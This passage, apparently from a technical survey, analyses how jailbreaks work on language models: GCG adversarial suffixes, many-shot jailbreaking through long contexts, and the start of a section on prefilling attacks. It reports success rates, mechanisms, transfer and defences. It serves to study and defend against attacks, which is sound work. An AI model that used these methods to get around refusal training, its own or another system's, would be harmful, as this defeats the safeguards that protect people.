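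**Restoring.** In a second experiment they used 300 pairs of prompts that shared a request, where one attack had failed and the other had succeeded. They recorded what attention added to the template tokens in the successful run and copied it into the failed run, leaving the failed prompt as it was. This was enough to make most of the failed attacks succeed. Copying it for the first few tokens of the answer as well made a small further difference. (A related finding, shallow alignment, is that refusal training mainly affects those first few tokens.)

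**Measuring dominance.** The next step was to measure how much of the information at the template tokens comes from the suffix. Let Y be the vector that attention adds to the last template token in some layer, and let Y_T be the part of it that comes from a group of tokens T. The dominance of T is

D_T = (Y_T · Y) / ‖Y‖²

and the dominances of all groups add up to 1. For example, suppose that Y is (3, 4), of which the suffix contributes (3, 3) and the request (0, 1). The suffix's dominance is (9 + 12)/25 = 0.84, and the request's is 4/25 = 0.16.

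Ben-Tov and colleagues compared six kinds of suffix on the same 30 harmful requests: random characters or words, irrelevant sentences, formatting directives such as an instruction to reply in capitals, demands for a harmless opening, demands for a cooperative opening, and GCG suffixes. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other kinds. In one example they traced layer by layer, the request's influence began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix dominated after layer 15.

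The formatting directives allow a direct comparison with style, because format is style in the narrow sense. A GCG suffix affects attention far more strongly than an ordinary formatting request does. But an instruction to use capitals is not an attack, so we can't tell from this comparison what a successful style-based jailbreak does to attention. The demand for a cooperative opening is closer to such a jailbreak, since people use it as a handwritten one, and it also had much lower dominance than the GCG suffixes.

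Among 350 GCG suffixes, those with greater dominance tended to be more universal. The rank correlation was strongest in layer 20, at 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62), which still leaves most of the difference between suffixes unexplained. The correlation persisted when dominance was measured only in attacks that the model had refused, so it is not simply a by-product of success.

Finally, they damped the flow of information without first identifying the suffix. They selected the 1% of attention contributions from the user's text to the template tokens with the highest attention scores, and scaled these down to a tenth. They tested this on 1,500 GCG prompts per model and measured the side effects with MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

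| Model | Attack success before | After | MMLU before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60% | 9% | 56.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60% | 16% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 24% | 67.3% | 66.7% |

The equal starting rates come from the choice of test prompts and don't mean that the models are equally vulnerable. In another experiment, the average suffix worked on 35% of requests to Qwen2.5, 11% to Gemma 2 and 2% to Llama 3.1.

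The blocking, copying and damping experiments are strong causal evidence that GCG suffixes work through attention at the template tokens, at least in small models. The suffix's position next to those tokens seems to matter less. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) placed the optimised tokens before the request, where they succeeded about 35% of the time on Llama 2 7B, compared with about 40% after it. This doesn't contradict Ben-Tov and colleagues, because attention can reach back over the whole prompt, but it rules out an explanation that depends on the string coming last.

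### Which concepts a suffix moves

Dominance measures how much of the information comes from the suffix, but not what that information is. To identify the information, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, built a dictionary of 1,036 concept vectors. A language model wrote pairs of stories, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite, such as honesty and deception. Each concept's vector is the difference between a model's average hidden states for the two sets of stories. The refusal direction is computed the same way.

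Researchers ran a faster version of GCG on three models and compared the models' hidden states at the last token before the answer, with and without the resulting suffixes. The suffixes moved the hidden states towards concepts such as harmful-content generation and secret disclosure. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling requests in cipher.

A suffix that disguised the request as innocent should do little to push a model towards generating harmful content. The result fits better with a model that detects what the user wants and moves towards providing it. The vectors' names should be treated with some caution, though, since a hidden state can score highly on one vector because it lies along a correlated one, as Scherbakov and colleagues point out.

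They also tested whether these shifts contribute to the attack. While the model answered requests that had suffixes, they pushed its hidden states back, away from the dangerous concepts, and scored how harmful the answers were from 0 to 1.

| Model | Suffix only | Pushed in random directions | Pushed away from dangerous concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.377 | 0.079 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.340 | 0.332 | 0.201 |

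For Qwen3-8B, random pushes of the same size reduced the score by 0.15, so about a third of the total reduction may come from disturbing the model in any direction. The rest depends on the specific direction. In Llama, random pushes did almost nothing, but the concept vectors removed less than half of the harm. Neither model refused more than 0.6% of harmless instructions under this treatment, so the pushes did not simply make the models refuse everything.

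### Why suffixes work on other requests and other models

The search fits a suffix to one request and one model, but many suffixes also work on other requests and other models. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied this transfer on four small open models in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model.

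If a suffix exploited something about its original topic, it should work best on similar requests. Similarity of meaning did help, but it accounted for less than 5% of the variation in every model. A much better predictor was the suffix push, which measures how far the suffix moves the hidden state h back along the refusal direction:

push = h(request) · r − h(request + suffix) · r

The analysis also included how strongly the request activates the refusal direction without a suffix and how far the suffix moves the hidden state perpendicular to that direction. With both held at their averages, a push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 21 for Qwen2.5 3B and by about 3 for Llama 3.2 1B. For Qwen, that would raise a 2% chance of success to 30%.

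Removing the refusal direction disables refusal, so a suffix that pushes hidden states away from it is expected to succeed more often. The small effect of topic is more informative. A suffix seems to weaken refusal in general, mostly regardless of what the user asks for. Some suffixes even failed on the request they were optimized for but worked on others. A change of tone might also weaken refusal in general, so this result alone does not rule out an effect of style.

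The wording of the request had a small influence on whether a suffix worked. Ball and colleagues rephrased each request ten times and found that suffixes worked less often on versions with a stronger projection onto the refusal direction, with correlations of −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2.

Transfer between models is harder to explain, because the second model has different weights. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) attributes the transfer of jailbreaks in general to similarity between the models' internal representations. If two models represent requests in similar ways, an input that exploits one model's representations should often work on the other.

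The evidence supports shared representations as an explanation for suffix transfer only within families of related models. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) measured how similarly pairs of models represent harmful requests and how often GCG suffixes transfer between them. The rank correlation was 0.91 within a family but −0.34 between families, where more similar pairs tended to have less transfer. Shared representations can't fully explain transfer if the relation changes sign.

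Wertheizer and colleagues also used the idea as a defense. They trained a model to represent harmful requests differently from a second, fixed model, without showing it any suffixes. On Mistral 7B, the success rate of suffixes from other models fell from 36% to 1.1%. But their full training objective also pulls harmful requests towards the refusal direction, which could protect a model regardless of why suffixes transfer. Separating the representations alone still reduced attack success substantially, though at full strength it also damaged answers to harmless prompts. Such a large change to a model could easily break a suffix optimized on another model.

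### Success on current models

Suffixes succeed far less often on larger and newer models than on the small models used in most of these experiments. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) ran the search directly on each target and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. On AdvBench, the attack succeeded 62.6% of the time against Qwen2.5 0.5B and 39.9% against Llama 3.2 1B, but only 4.0% against gpt-oss-20b, an open model OpenAI released in 2025. Its success rate against gpt-oss-20b was higher, 12.3%, on requests about code.

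Programs that check only how an answer begins gave much higher rates for all three models. This check is especially poor for suffixes, because the search optimises the beginning of the answer and the model may still refuse afterwards.

An attacker can't compute gradients for a closed model, so they have to rely on suffixes optimized on an open one. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) measured this kind of transfer for prompt injection, a related attack. The attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent should ignore them. The search ran on Qwen3-4B, either for one task at a time or for many at once, and the resulting strings were then tested unchanged on other models.

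| Target model | Suffixes for one task | Suffixes for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

These rates cover only attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B, so they would be lower across all attempts. They are also only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, because ignoring a planted instruction is a different task from refusing a harmful request. Still, they suggest that a suffix from a small open model is a weak attack on leading closed models from other families. The three most resistant models date from 2025. The experiments on attention and concepts therefore explain a mechanism in open models of up to about 8 billion parameters, and it is an open question whether the few suffixes that succeed against larger models work the same way.

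### Suffixes as features

The best argument for treating suffixes as style draws on research on images. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that adversarial examples are "features", patterns that help a network classify its training images although people can't see them. If suffixes are features in this sense, they activate something familiar to the model even when the string is new. The familiar-variation condition could then hold for the feature, even though it fails for the text.

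Unreadable strings can carry meaning for a model. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a gradient-guided search to turn short factual passages into strings that look like noise but that a model can translate back. They then asked questions about the passages in plain English. Five models not used in the search answered 80% of the questions correctly from the strings, compared with 98% from the original text and 54% from a version with shuffled words and added symbols. On simple arithmetic problems, the figures were 54%, 88% and 27%.

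But Duan and colleagues searched for strings with a particular meaning, starting from the shuffled words of the original passage. A GCG search optimizes only for a response that begins by agreeing, so the suffix it finds need not mean anything. Their passages and problems were also harmless, so the experiment shows that an unreadable suffix could act through its meaning, but not that jailbreak suffixes do.

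Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, tested the idea on refusals. They took 1,000 harmless prompts and had Llama 2 rewrite the answers as point-by-point lists or as poems. GPT-4 filtered out anything harmful. For each format, they then searched for a single suffix that would make a model answer any prompt in that format. The search did not reward harmful answers. They then added the suffixes to the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench.

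| Suffix | Model | Harmless prompts answered in the format | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Llama 2 7B | 87% | 67.8% |
| Poem | Llama 2 7B | 88% | 0.0% |
| List | Mistral 7B | 88% | 88.3% |
| Poem | Mistral 7B | 77% | 66.8% |

The list suffix did almost as well on Llama 2 as the best of 1,000 GCG suffixes, which succeeded 76.7% of the time. Zhao and colleagues also searched for suffixes using harmful requests and answers, then added those suffixes to harmless prompts. One suffix made Llama 2 answer 79% of the harmless prompts in bullet points and jailbroke it on 78% of the harmful ones. Others, made of vectors that correspond to no tokens, produced repetitive answers or answers resembling programs in BASIC. Zhao and colleagues could not recognise a style in every suffix, and they acknowledge that some may act through features that people can't identify.

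This partly restores the familiar-variation condition. A list suffix meets the first half of the condition because lists vary in ordinary text. The second half requires a correlation with refusal, which is plausible because assistants often give instructions as numbered steps and usually refuse in a sentence or two of prose. A model could learn that a list and a refusal rarely occur together. Zhao and colleagues inferred the role of the format from the model's behaviour, but confirming the correlation would require counting formats in the training data.

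Even if the correlation exists, it concerns the format of the answer. The content-style graph would need a node for responses to describe a suffix that works by making the model write a list.

The poem suffix is a more serious difficulty because it induced its format on Llama 2 as reliably as the list suffix did, yet never produced a jailbreak. Poetry is clearly a style, so activating a familiar style is not sufficient for a jailbreak. One could reply that a model can easily refuse in verse but rarely refuses in a list, which would make the negative correlation with refusal stronger for lists.

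Another explanation doesn't depend on the training data. Zhao and colleagues compared the model's last hidden state for a request with a suffix to its states for the request alone and the suffix alone. They used vector versions of the two suffixes, which succeeded 99.4% of the time for lists and 3.8% for poems on Llama 2. With the poem suffix, the combined state had a correlation of 0.95 with the request's state and 0.54 with the suffix's. With the list suffix, the correlations were 0.47 with the request's state and 0.78 with the suffix's. Only the suffix that jailbroke the model outweighed the request, as the work of Ben-Tov and colleagues would predict. Both suffixes carried a style, so the presence of a style doesn't explain why one succeeded far more often.

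Asking for a numbered list in ordinary words would help to decide between these explanations. If the format itself prevents refusal, this request should work nearly as well as the suffix. If it works much less well, the suffix's effect must come from something else the search added, such as a strong influence on the model's attention.

The features argument also raises doubt about the same-request condition, because a suffix that carries meaning may change what the user is asking for. A list suffix changes only the format, but a string that the model reads as "this is fiction" could change the purpose of the request, as readable role-play can. A suffix with more meaning is easier to call familiar, but it is harder to be sure that the content stayed the same.

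Suffixes built from a familiar format therefore meet half of the condition, but the correlation with refusal has not been measured. For GCG suffixes in general, the evidence for a learned style is much weaker than the evidence that they displace the request in the model's attention.

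## Many-shot jailbreaking through long contexts

If a prompt contains twenty English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a twenty-first English word, a language model will usually translate that word too, even without instructions. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model learns the task from examples in its prompt, while its weights stay the same.

Many-shot jailbreaking uses this ability to get around refusal training. The attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges, called "shots", in which a user makes harmful requests and an assistant complies, and then adds the real request, worded as plainly as before. The attack became practical in 2023, when the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as ten million.

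Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tried the attack on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, with four kinds of harmful request. They counted the harmful answers using a classifier that agreed with human labels about 98% of the time.

| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
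| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

On HarmBench, prompts with 128 examples succeeded against the same model 31% of the time, compared with 2% for PAIR's role-plays. Success rates vary widely among newer models. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a different judge and measured 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3 with 256 examples. The rate was above 60% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with fewer examples.

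### The power law

Success rates reveal little about short prompts, because they stay near zero. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the negative log-probability of a harmful answer, which falls as the answer becomes more likely. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law in the number of examples n:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C · n^(−a) + K

C sets the height of the curve, a sets how fast it falls, and K is the level at which it flattens out. If C = 4, a = 0.5 and K = 0, the average is 4 with one example, 1 with 16 and 0.25 with 256. If the harmful answer were a single word with the same probability for every request, these averages would correspond to probabilities of 2%, 37% and 78%.

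Suppose that C doubles to 8. Reaching an average of 1 then takes 64 examples instead of 16, four times as many. In general, doubling C multiplies the required number by 2^(1/a), so with a = 0.25 the attacker would need sixteen times as many.

The negative log-probabilities measured for real answers were often in the hundreds, because each is for one particular text and adds up over all its tokens. The curve therefore shows how the attack grows, but its height can't be read as a success rate.

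When K is zero, taking logarithms turns the power law into a straight line, log C − a log n, with intercept log C and slope −a. Anil and colleagues found such lines for five models from four developers. They also found them on six ordinary question-answering tests, using the model from which Claude 2.0 was made. This is some evidence that the attack relies on the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. On many tasks, larger models had steeper slopes, so they learned faster from examples, including harmful ones.

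A simple model of attention can produce a power law. In the version that Anil and colleagues analysed, each example yields a vector, and one attention head passes the average of these vectors on to the final question. With n random examples, the average differs from its long-run value by an error that shrinks like 1/√n. The effects of errors in opposite directions cancel on average, leaving only the effect of the squared error, which shrinks like 1/n. The expected success rate therefore approaches its limit as a power law with exponent 1. Anil and colleagues left the question of whether real models do this to later work.

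### Format and number of examples

Anil and colleagues changed the labels that mark who is speaking in the dialogues. In one version they swapped the user's label with the assistant's, in another they translated both labels into a different language, and in a third they used "Question" and "Answer". Each change moved the intercept considerably but hardly affected the slope, which measures how much each further example adds. If many-shot jailbreaking worked through style, these changes should have altered the slope.

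Since the intercept and the slope term add in the logarithm, the format and the number of examples affected the attack separately. A new format gave the attacker a one-time gain or loss, but adding examples still had much the same effect as before.

Hidden states suggest why the effect of format is one-off. Anil and colleagues computed the difference between a model's average hidden states at the assistant's label and at the user's label, then replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange". Within the first few exchanges, the hidden states at the new words lined up with this difference, so that one word came to stand for the user and the other for the assistant. Once the model has learned the new labels, it can learn from the exchanges as usual.

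The format changes were small, though. Anil and colleagues wrote in their April 2024 preprint that they had translated the dialogues, but in the published version they wrote that they had translated only the labels. If the later wording is right, nearly all of the text stayed in its original language, so the experiment did not test a real change of language.

The test also used only Claude 2.0 and a single task. In that task, the examples show an assistant answering harmless questions with insults, and the final question is also harmless, such as one about buying a guitar.

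*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with false labels in place of the special tokens that normally mark the speakers. For insults, the slope was −0.013 with either kind of label, which agrees with the earlier result. But for three collections of harmful requests, the false labels made the slope significantly flatter.

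The new labels seemed to strengthen the attack on Claude 2.0, perhaps because refusal training had not covered them, as Anil and colleagues suggest. But on Llama, false labels weakened the attack, and in three of the four collections they stopped it at the longest prompts that fit in the context window.

So the clean separation holds for insults in two models but fails for harmful requests in one of them. A content-style explanation still has to account for the slope, because two hundred exchanges can have the same style as twenty and yet have a much larger effect.

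### What refusal training changes

Anil and colleagues tracked how the power law changed during the later stages of training. Supervised training on good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from ratings of its own answers, both raised the intercept but did not reduce the exponent. In the numerical example, this is like raising C from 4 to 8. The model becomes safer at any given length, and the attacker needs four times as many examples.

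They then trained the model to give harmless responses to attack prompts with up to ten examples, and tested it on prompts with up to 30. Again, the intercept rose and the slope for harmful answers stayed about the same. When the examples showed good behaviour instead, the slope for good answers fell to roughly zero. The model now behaved well without examples, but it could still learn bad behaviour from examples in the prompt.

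Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result when they fine-tuned Llama on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot attacks that end in a proper response. The slope disappeared in three of their four collections and was much flatter in the fourth. After fine-tuning, attacks with the maximum number of examples, usually 48, almost never succeeded. The model could still learn a harmless new task from examples in its prompt.

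The two results may be compatible. Ackerman and Panickssery used a context of about 8,000 tokens and trained on attacks as long as those in their tests, whereas Anil and colleagues tested on attacks up to three times as long as those in training. For the collection where some slope remained, Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would begin to work again at around 256 examples. So ordinary refusal training does not change the exponent, but training on long attacks can reduce it, at least over the lengths used in training.

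### Bayesian updating

One explanation treats in-context learning as inference about what kind of text the model is reading. Suppose that there are two possibilities: the assistant in this text complies with everything (A), or it refuses harmful requests (R). Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each after seeing the examples D:

P(A | D) = P(D | A) · P(A) / P(D)

and likewise for R. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(D):

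P(A | D) / P(R | D) = [P(A) / P(R)] · [P(D | A) / P(D | R)]

The left side is the posterior odds, and the right side is the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds describe the model before it has seen any examples, and the likelihood ratio measures how much better A predicts the examples than R does. If the n examples are independent and each has the same ratio Λ, the posterior odds are the prior odds times Λⁿ.

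If the prior odds of A are 1 to 1,000 and Λ = 2, the odds after five examples are 32 to 1,000, a probability of 3%. After ten examples they are 1,024 to 1,000, or 51%, and after fifteen the probability is 97%. The first few examples appear to do nothing, and then the behaviour changes quickly, although every example doubles the odds. If refusal training lowers the prior odds to 1 to 1,000,000, the attacker needs twenty examples instead of ten to reach even odds.

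Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this idea into a curve that they could fit to measurements. In the case of two possibilities, the probability of the next example after n others is

(p₁ⁿ⁺¹ρ₁ + p₂ⁿ⁺¹ρ₂) / (p₁ⁿρ₁ + p₂ⁿρ₂),

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the priors, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two possibilities give to each example. This is the average of p₁ and p₂, weighted by how likely each possibility has become. They also multiply n by a fitted constant, so that an example can count for more or less than one full update.

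The constant matters because an ideal reasoner might change its mind much faster than Claude 2.0 did. Suppose a complying assistant would produce each example with probability 0.8 and a refusing one with probability 0.01. Each example then multiplies the odds of a complying assistant by 80. Two examples are enough to raise those odds from 1:1,000 to more than 6:1, whereas Claude 2.0 typically needed dozens.

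Arora and colleagues first tested the Bayesian curve on small models that they had trained on artificial text from five random processes. They knew the true priors were equal, and the fitted priors came out roughly equal too. When they fitted each curve to the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest, the Bayesian curve had an average error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law.

Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B Base, which has only been pretrained, with the Instruct version, which has also been trained to follow instructions and refuse. On HarmBench requests and three tests of undesirable personality traits, the Instruct model had lower fitted priors for the unsafe behaviour. With enough examples, the posterior still rose to its maximum in both models. They conclude that the additional training lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour without changing the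 model's ability to learn it from examples. This matches the finding that refusal training changes the intercept but not the slope.

But other curves fit about as well as the Bayesian one. Across seven instruction-trained models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian curve, 0.168 for a power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The statement about priors is therefore an interpretation of fitted numbers, and someone who preferred another curve would describe the same training differently. Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

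The simple Bayesian law and the power law also differ in how many more examples an attacker needs after refusal training. In the Bayesian example, a prior a thousand times lower adds ten examples, while a higher intercept in the power law multiplies the number needed.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, reconcile the two by letting evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples:

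log posterior odds = log prior odds + b · n^(1−α),

with α between 0 and 1 and b a positive constant. If α is 0.5, evidence grows with the square root of n. Lowering the prior odds from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 doubles the evidence needed to reach even odds, and so quadruples the number of examples.

They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with up to 128 examples, using yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism. They also steered the model by adding a direction to its hidden states, much as Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction. Steering shifted the learning curve the way a change of prior would. For steering strengths that the researchers had left out of the fit, predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98.

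This is strong evidence that the effects of steering and examples add in log odds. It is weaker evidence that the model performs Bayesian inference, since any process with effects that add this way would produce the same curves. The questions were also much simpler than requests for harmful instructions.

A Bayesian explanation also predicts, whatever the exact shape of the curve, that the mix of examples should matter even when their number stays the same. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026), each complying example adds evidence for the harmful behaviour and each benign one subtracts some. For example, if the prior odds of the harmful behaviour are 1 to 1,000 and each example changes them by a factor of two, twenty complying examples raise the odds to about 1,000 to 1. Fifteen complying and five refusing examples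 make the odds about even, and ten of each leave them at 1 to 1,000. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues report that in several models that take both images and text, jailbreak success did rise with the share of harmful examples.

They also looked for separate safe and harmful modes in the hidden states of one such model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Two clusters fit the states better than one, three or four. However, the states came from responses to different mixes of examples, and a model that sometimes complies and sometimes refuses might show two clusters for reasons unrelated to Bayesian updating.

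The effects of example topic fit the Bayesian picture reasonably well. Anil and colleagues failed to get deceptive content from Claude 2.0 using only examples about discrimination, but a mix of examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. Examples about one topic are equally good evidence for an assistant that complies only on that topic and for one that complies with everything, whereas varied examples favour the second.

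### Implicit fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues propose that a model that reads N harmful exchanges in a prompt behaves, for the length of that prompt, like a model fine-tuned on them.

They first recorded the hidden state at the last token of a prompt for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Each prompt contained the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples. They plotted these states on a two-dimensional map fitted to ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. After one example, the states lay among those of harmful prompts. The states moved steadily as the number of examples grew, and after 16 they lay on the harmless side.

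Two pieces of mathematics connect this drift to training. The first concerns one layer of the model. Let A(x) be the output of attention for a request on its own, A(D, x) the output when the examples D come before it, and W the weight matrix that acts on this output. Then

W · A(D, x) = (W + ΔW) · A(x), with ΔW = W · [A(D, x) − A(x)] · A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

So the examples affect this step exactly as a change in its weights would. The stored weights do not change, unlike in real fine-tuning. The equation also holds for every context, including a harmless one, so it does not show that harmful examples act like harmful training.

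For that, Chen and colleagues use a second formula. Let Z(x; θ) be the hidden state for the request and Lᵢ the loss on the harmful answer in example i. They represent the state after reading the examples as the state that a training step with step size η would produce, and approximate it by

Z(x; θ) − (η/N) · Σᵢ ∇Z(x; θ) · ∇Lᵢ,

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights. Each example contributes a separate push, in the direction in which training on that example would move the hidden state.

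The equivalence with fine-tuning depends on this first-order approximation, which is reliable only for small changes. The observed drift may not be small, since it carries the hidden state from one group of prompts to another. The formula also divides by N, so with η fixed, sixteen similar examples would push the state no further than one. The step size would have to grow with N to explain a drift that grows with N. Finally, the formula assumes that the examples act as a training step, which is the claim in question.

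The drift is compatible with Bayesian updating, which also predicts a gradual change as examples accumulate. A position on the harmless side does not mean that the model has stopped recognising harm, because a model can recognise harm without refusing.

Chen and colleagues derived a defense from their explanation. If harmful examples push the hidden state one way, a safe example should push it back. They added one fixed exchange, a harmful request with a refusal, after the attacker's final request. On HarmBench requests to Llama, the attack success rate fell from 63.5% to 4.2%, and it remained about that low with up to 256 harmful examples. Its position made a large difference:

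| Position of the safety example | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safety example | 63.5% |
| Before the harmful examples | 58.0% |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% |
| After the real request | 4.2% |

Neither a plain sum of pushes nor the simple Bayesian law predicts this table, because adding pushes or multiplying likelihood ratios gives the same result in any order. Anil and colleagues had seen something similar with Claude 2.0. Twenty refusals placed before a 205-example attack lowered its success rate only from 61% to 54%, whereas a written warning both before and after the attack lowered it to 2%.

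The safety example works best when it comes after the real request, which also fits badly with the formula. Chen and colleagues describe the example as moving the hidden state of that request. But each token in these models receives information only from earlier tokens, so an example placed after the request can't change the request's hidden states. It can affect only what follows, including the tokens from which the model starts its answer.

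The refusal at the end seems to make the model act again on a distinction between harmful and harmless requests that it could still make. If the model were only continuing the refusal it had just read, it should also refuse more harmless requests. But Llama's refusal rate on XSTest's harmless questions only went from 9.0% to 9.2%, and its score on a mathematics test dropped by only 0.3 points.

### Context length

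Both explanations assume that the model learns from the examples. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, asked whether the length of the context might be responsible instead. In most many-shot experiments, adding examples also lengthens the context, so the power law alone can't separate the two effects.

Researchers tested open models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families on 50 clearly harmful requests, with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. They first filled contexts of the same length with about 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples. Success depended mainly on context length and much less on the number of examples. They then replaced the harmful examples with harmless questions and answers, ordinary prose or meaningless text. In the Llama models, harmless exchanges worked at least as well as harmful ones, and in Llama 3.1 so did meaningless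 text. Meaningless text doesn't show an assistant complying with anything, so the model can't have learned compliance from it.

The main weakness of this evidence is that these prompts also opened with a malicious instruction, which is itself a jailbreak attempt. The long filler may only have made the models worse at refusing it. With a harmless instruction, the models largely resisted, though attacks succeeded somewhat more often near the longest contexts. The experiments therefore show that length can contribute to a failure of refusal, but not that length alone produces the many-shot effect.

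Refusal training may also have distorted the comparison. In Llama 3.1 8B Base, harmful examples worked better than harmless ones, as in-context learning predicts. The order reversed only in the Instruct version. Meta has reported that it trained Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks. A model trained this way might take a series of harmful exchanges as a sign that it should refuse. The examples would then encourage both compliance and refusal, and they could work no better than filler even though the model was learning from them.

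With a malicious instruction, success typically rose with length, fell, and then rose again near the maximum length, which no simple power law describes. Kim and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for varied topics, contrary to the result for Claude 2.0. They suggest that the source of the examples may matter, since they took theirs from public collections, while Anil and colleagues had a model write new ones.

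Several other results are hard to explain by length alone. Examples on varied topics got Claude 2.0 to produce deceptive content, but examples about discrimination did not. In Llama 3.1, false speaker labels stopped most attacks without making them much shorter. The safety example that Chen and colleagues added nearly eliminates the attack, even though it makes the prompt slightly longer.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

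An experiment could separate length from learning by keeping the final request and the number of tokens constant, leaving out any malicious instruction, and varying only what fills the context. It should include a model that has had refusal training but no special training against many-shot attacks. The three explanations predict different effects on the attack success rate:

| Filling of the context | Bayesian updating | Implicit fine-tuning | Context length |
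|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant complies with harmful requests | Large rise | Large rise | Large rise |
| Half complying, half refusing | Much smaller rise | Much smaller rise | Large rise |
| Harmless questions and answers | Little change | Same direction as training on them | Large rise |
| Meaningless text | Little change | Same direction as training on it | Large rise |

The prediction that harmless exchanges will cause little change follows from the likelihood ratio. An assistant that complies with everything and one that refuses only harmful requests would answer a gardening question the same way, so the exchange isn't evidence for either.

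Distinguishing Bayesian updating from implicit fine-tuning requires examining the model's internal states. Researchers could fine-tune a copy of the model very slightly on the examples from one prompt and record how the hidden state for the final request changes. They would then compare this change with the one the same examples cause when included in the original model's prompt. If the fine-tuning explanation is right, the two changes should point in similar directions. They should also match better than changes from two different sets of harmful examples, since otherwise the similarity might reflect only a general tendency towards compliance.

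A good match would not refute the Bayesian explanation, because a model could update its probabilities in a roughly Bayesian way through steps that resemble training. A poor match would be more informative, because it would leave fine-tuning as little more than an analogy. The experiment should also vary the order of the examples, because the simple forms of both explanations fail to account for order effects.

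On current evidence, learning from the examples explains more about many-shot jailbreaking than context length does. It accounts for the effects of topic and of the share of harmful examples, and for the similar power laws on harmless tasks. Length seems to have an additional effect in some open models, particularly when something else in the prompt already makes them more likely to comply.

### Whether the examples change the request

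The wording of the final request stays the same, but the exchanges before it might still change what the user is asking for, depending on the task.

In the insult task, the examples clearly change what the user is asking for. Someone who asks about buying a guitar normally wants advice, but after a hundred exchanges full of insults they probably want an insult, and only the examples indicate this. The personality tests are similar, because the examples establish which character the model should play. The same-request condition therefore fails in both cases, including the task where Anil and colleagues found that format changes the intercept but not the slope.

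Requests for harmful help, by contrast, meet the same-request condition. A request for a disinformation campaign asks for the same thing with or without other exchanges before it, and the model should refuse it either way. In the experiment on deception, examples about other kinds of harm worked about as well, so the examples do not need to describe what the user wants. The examples seem to convey how the assistant in this conversation behaves.

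The familiar-variation condition is harder to judge. In ordinary conversations, an assistant that has answered the last ten questions usually answers the next one too. A model could learn this correlation between earlier and later compliance from its training data. But the correlation is with the assistant's earlier behaviour rather than the wording of the request, and the content-style graph has no node for earlier turns.

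The model's weights stay the same throughout. The attacker writes the earlier answers attributed to the assistant, and the model writes the whole final answer.

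## Answers begun by the attacker

A prefilling attack goes further than a many-shot prompt because the attacker also writes the beginning of the model's answer. The attacker leaves the harmful request in plain wording and supplies an opening such as "Sure, here is", which the model then continues.

This is possible because a language model chooses each token based on the request x and the answer so far. It normally draws its first token from the distribution π_θ(· | x). If the attacker supplies an opening a, the model draws its next token from π_θ(· | x, a), as it would if it had written a itself.

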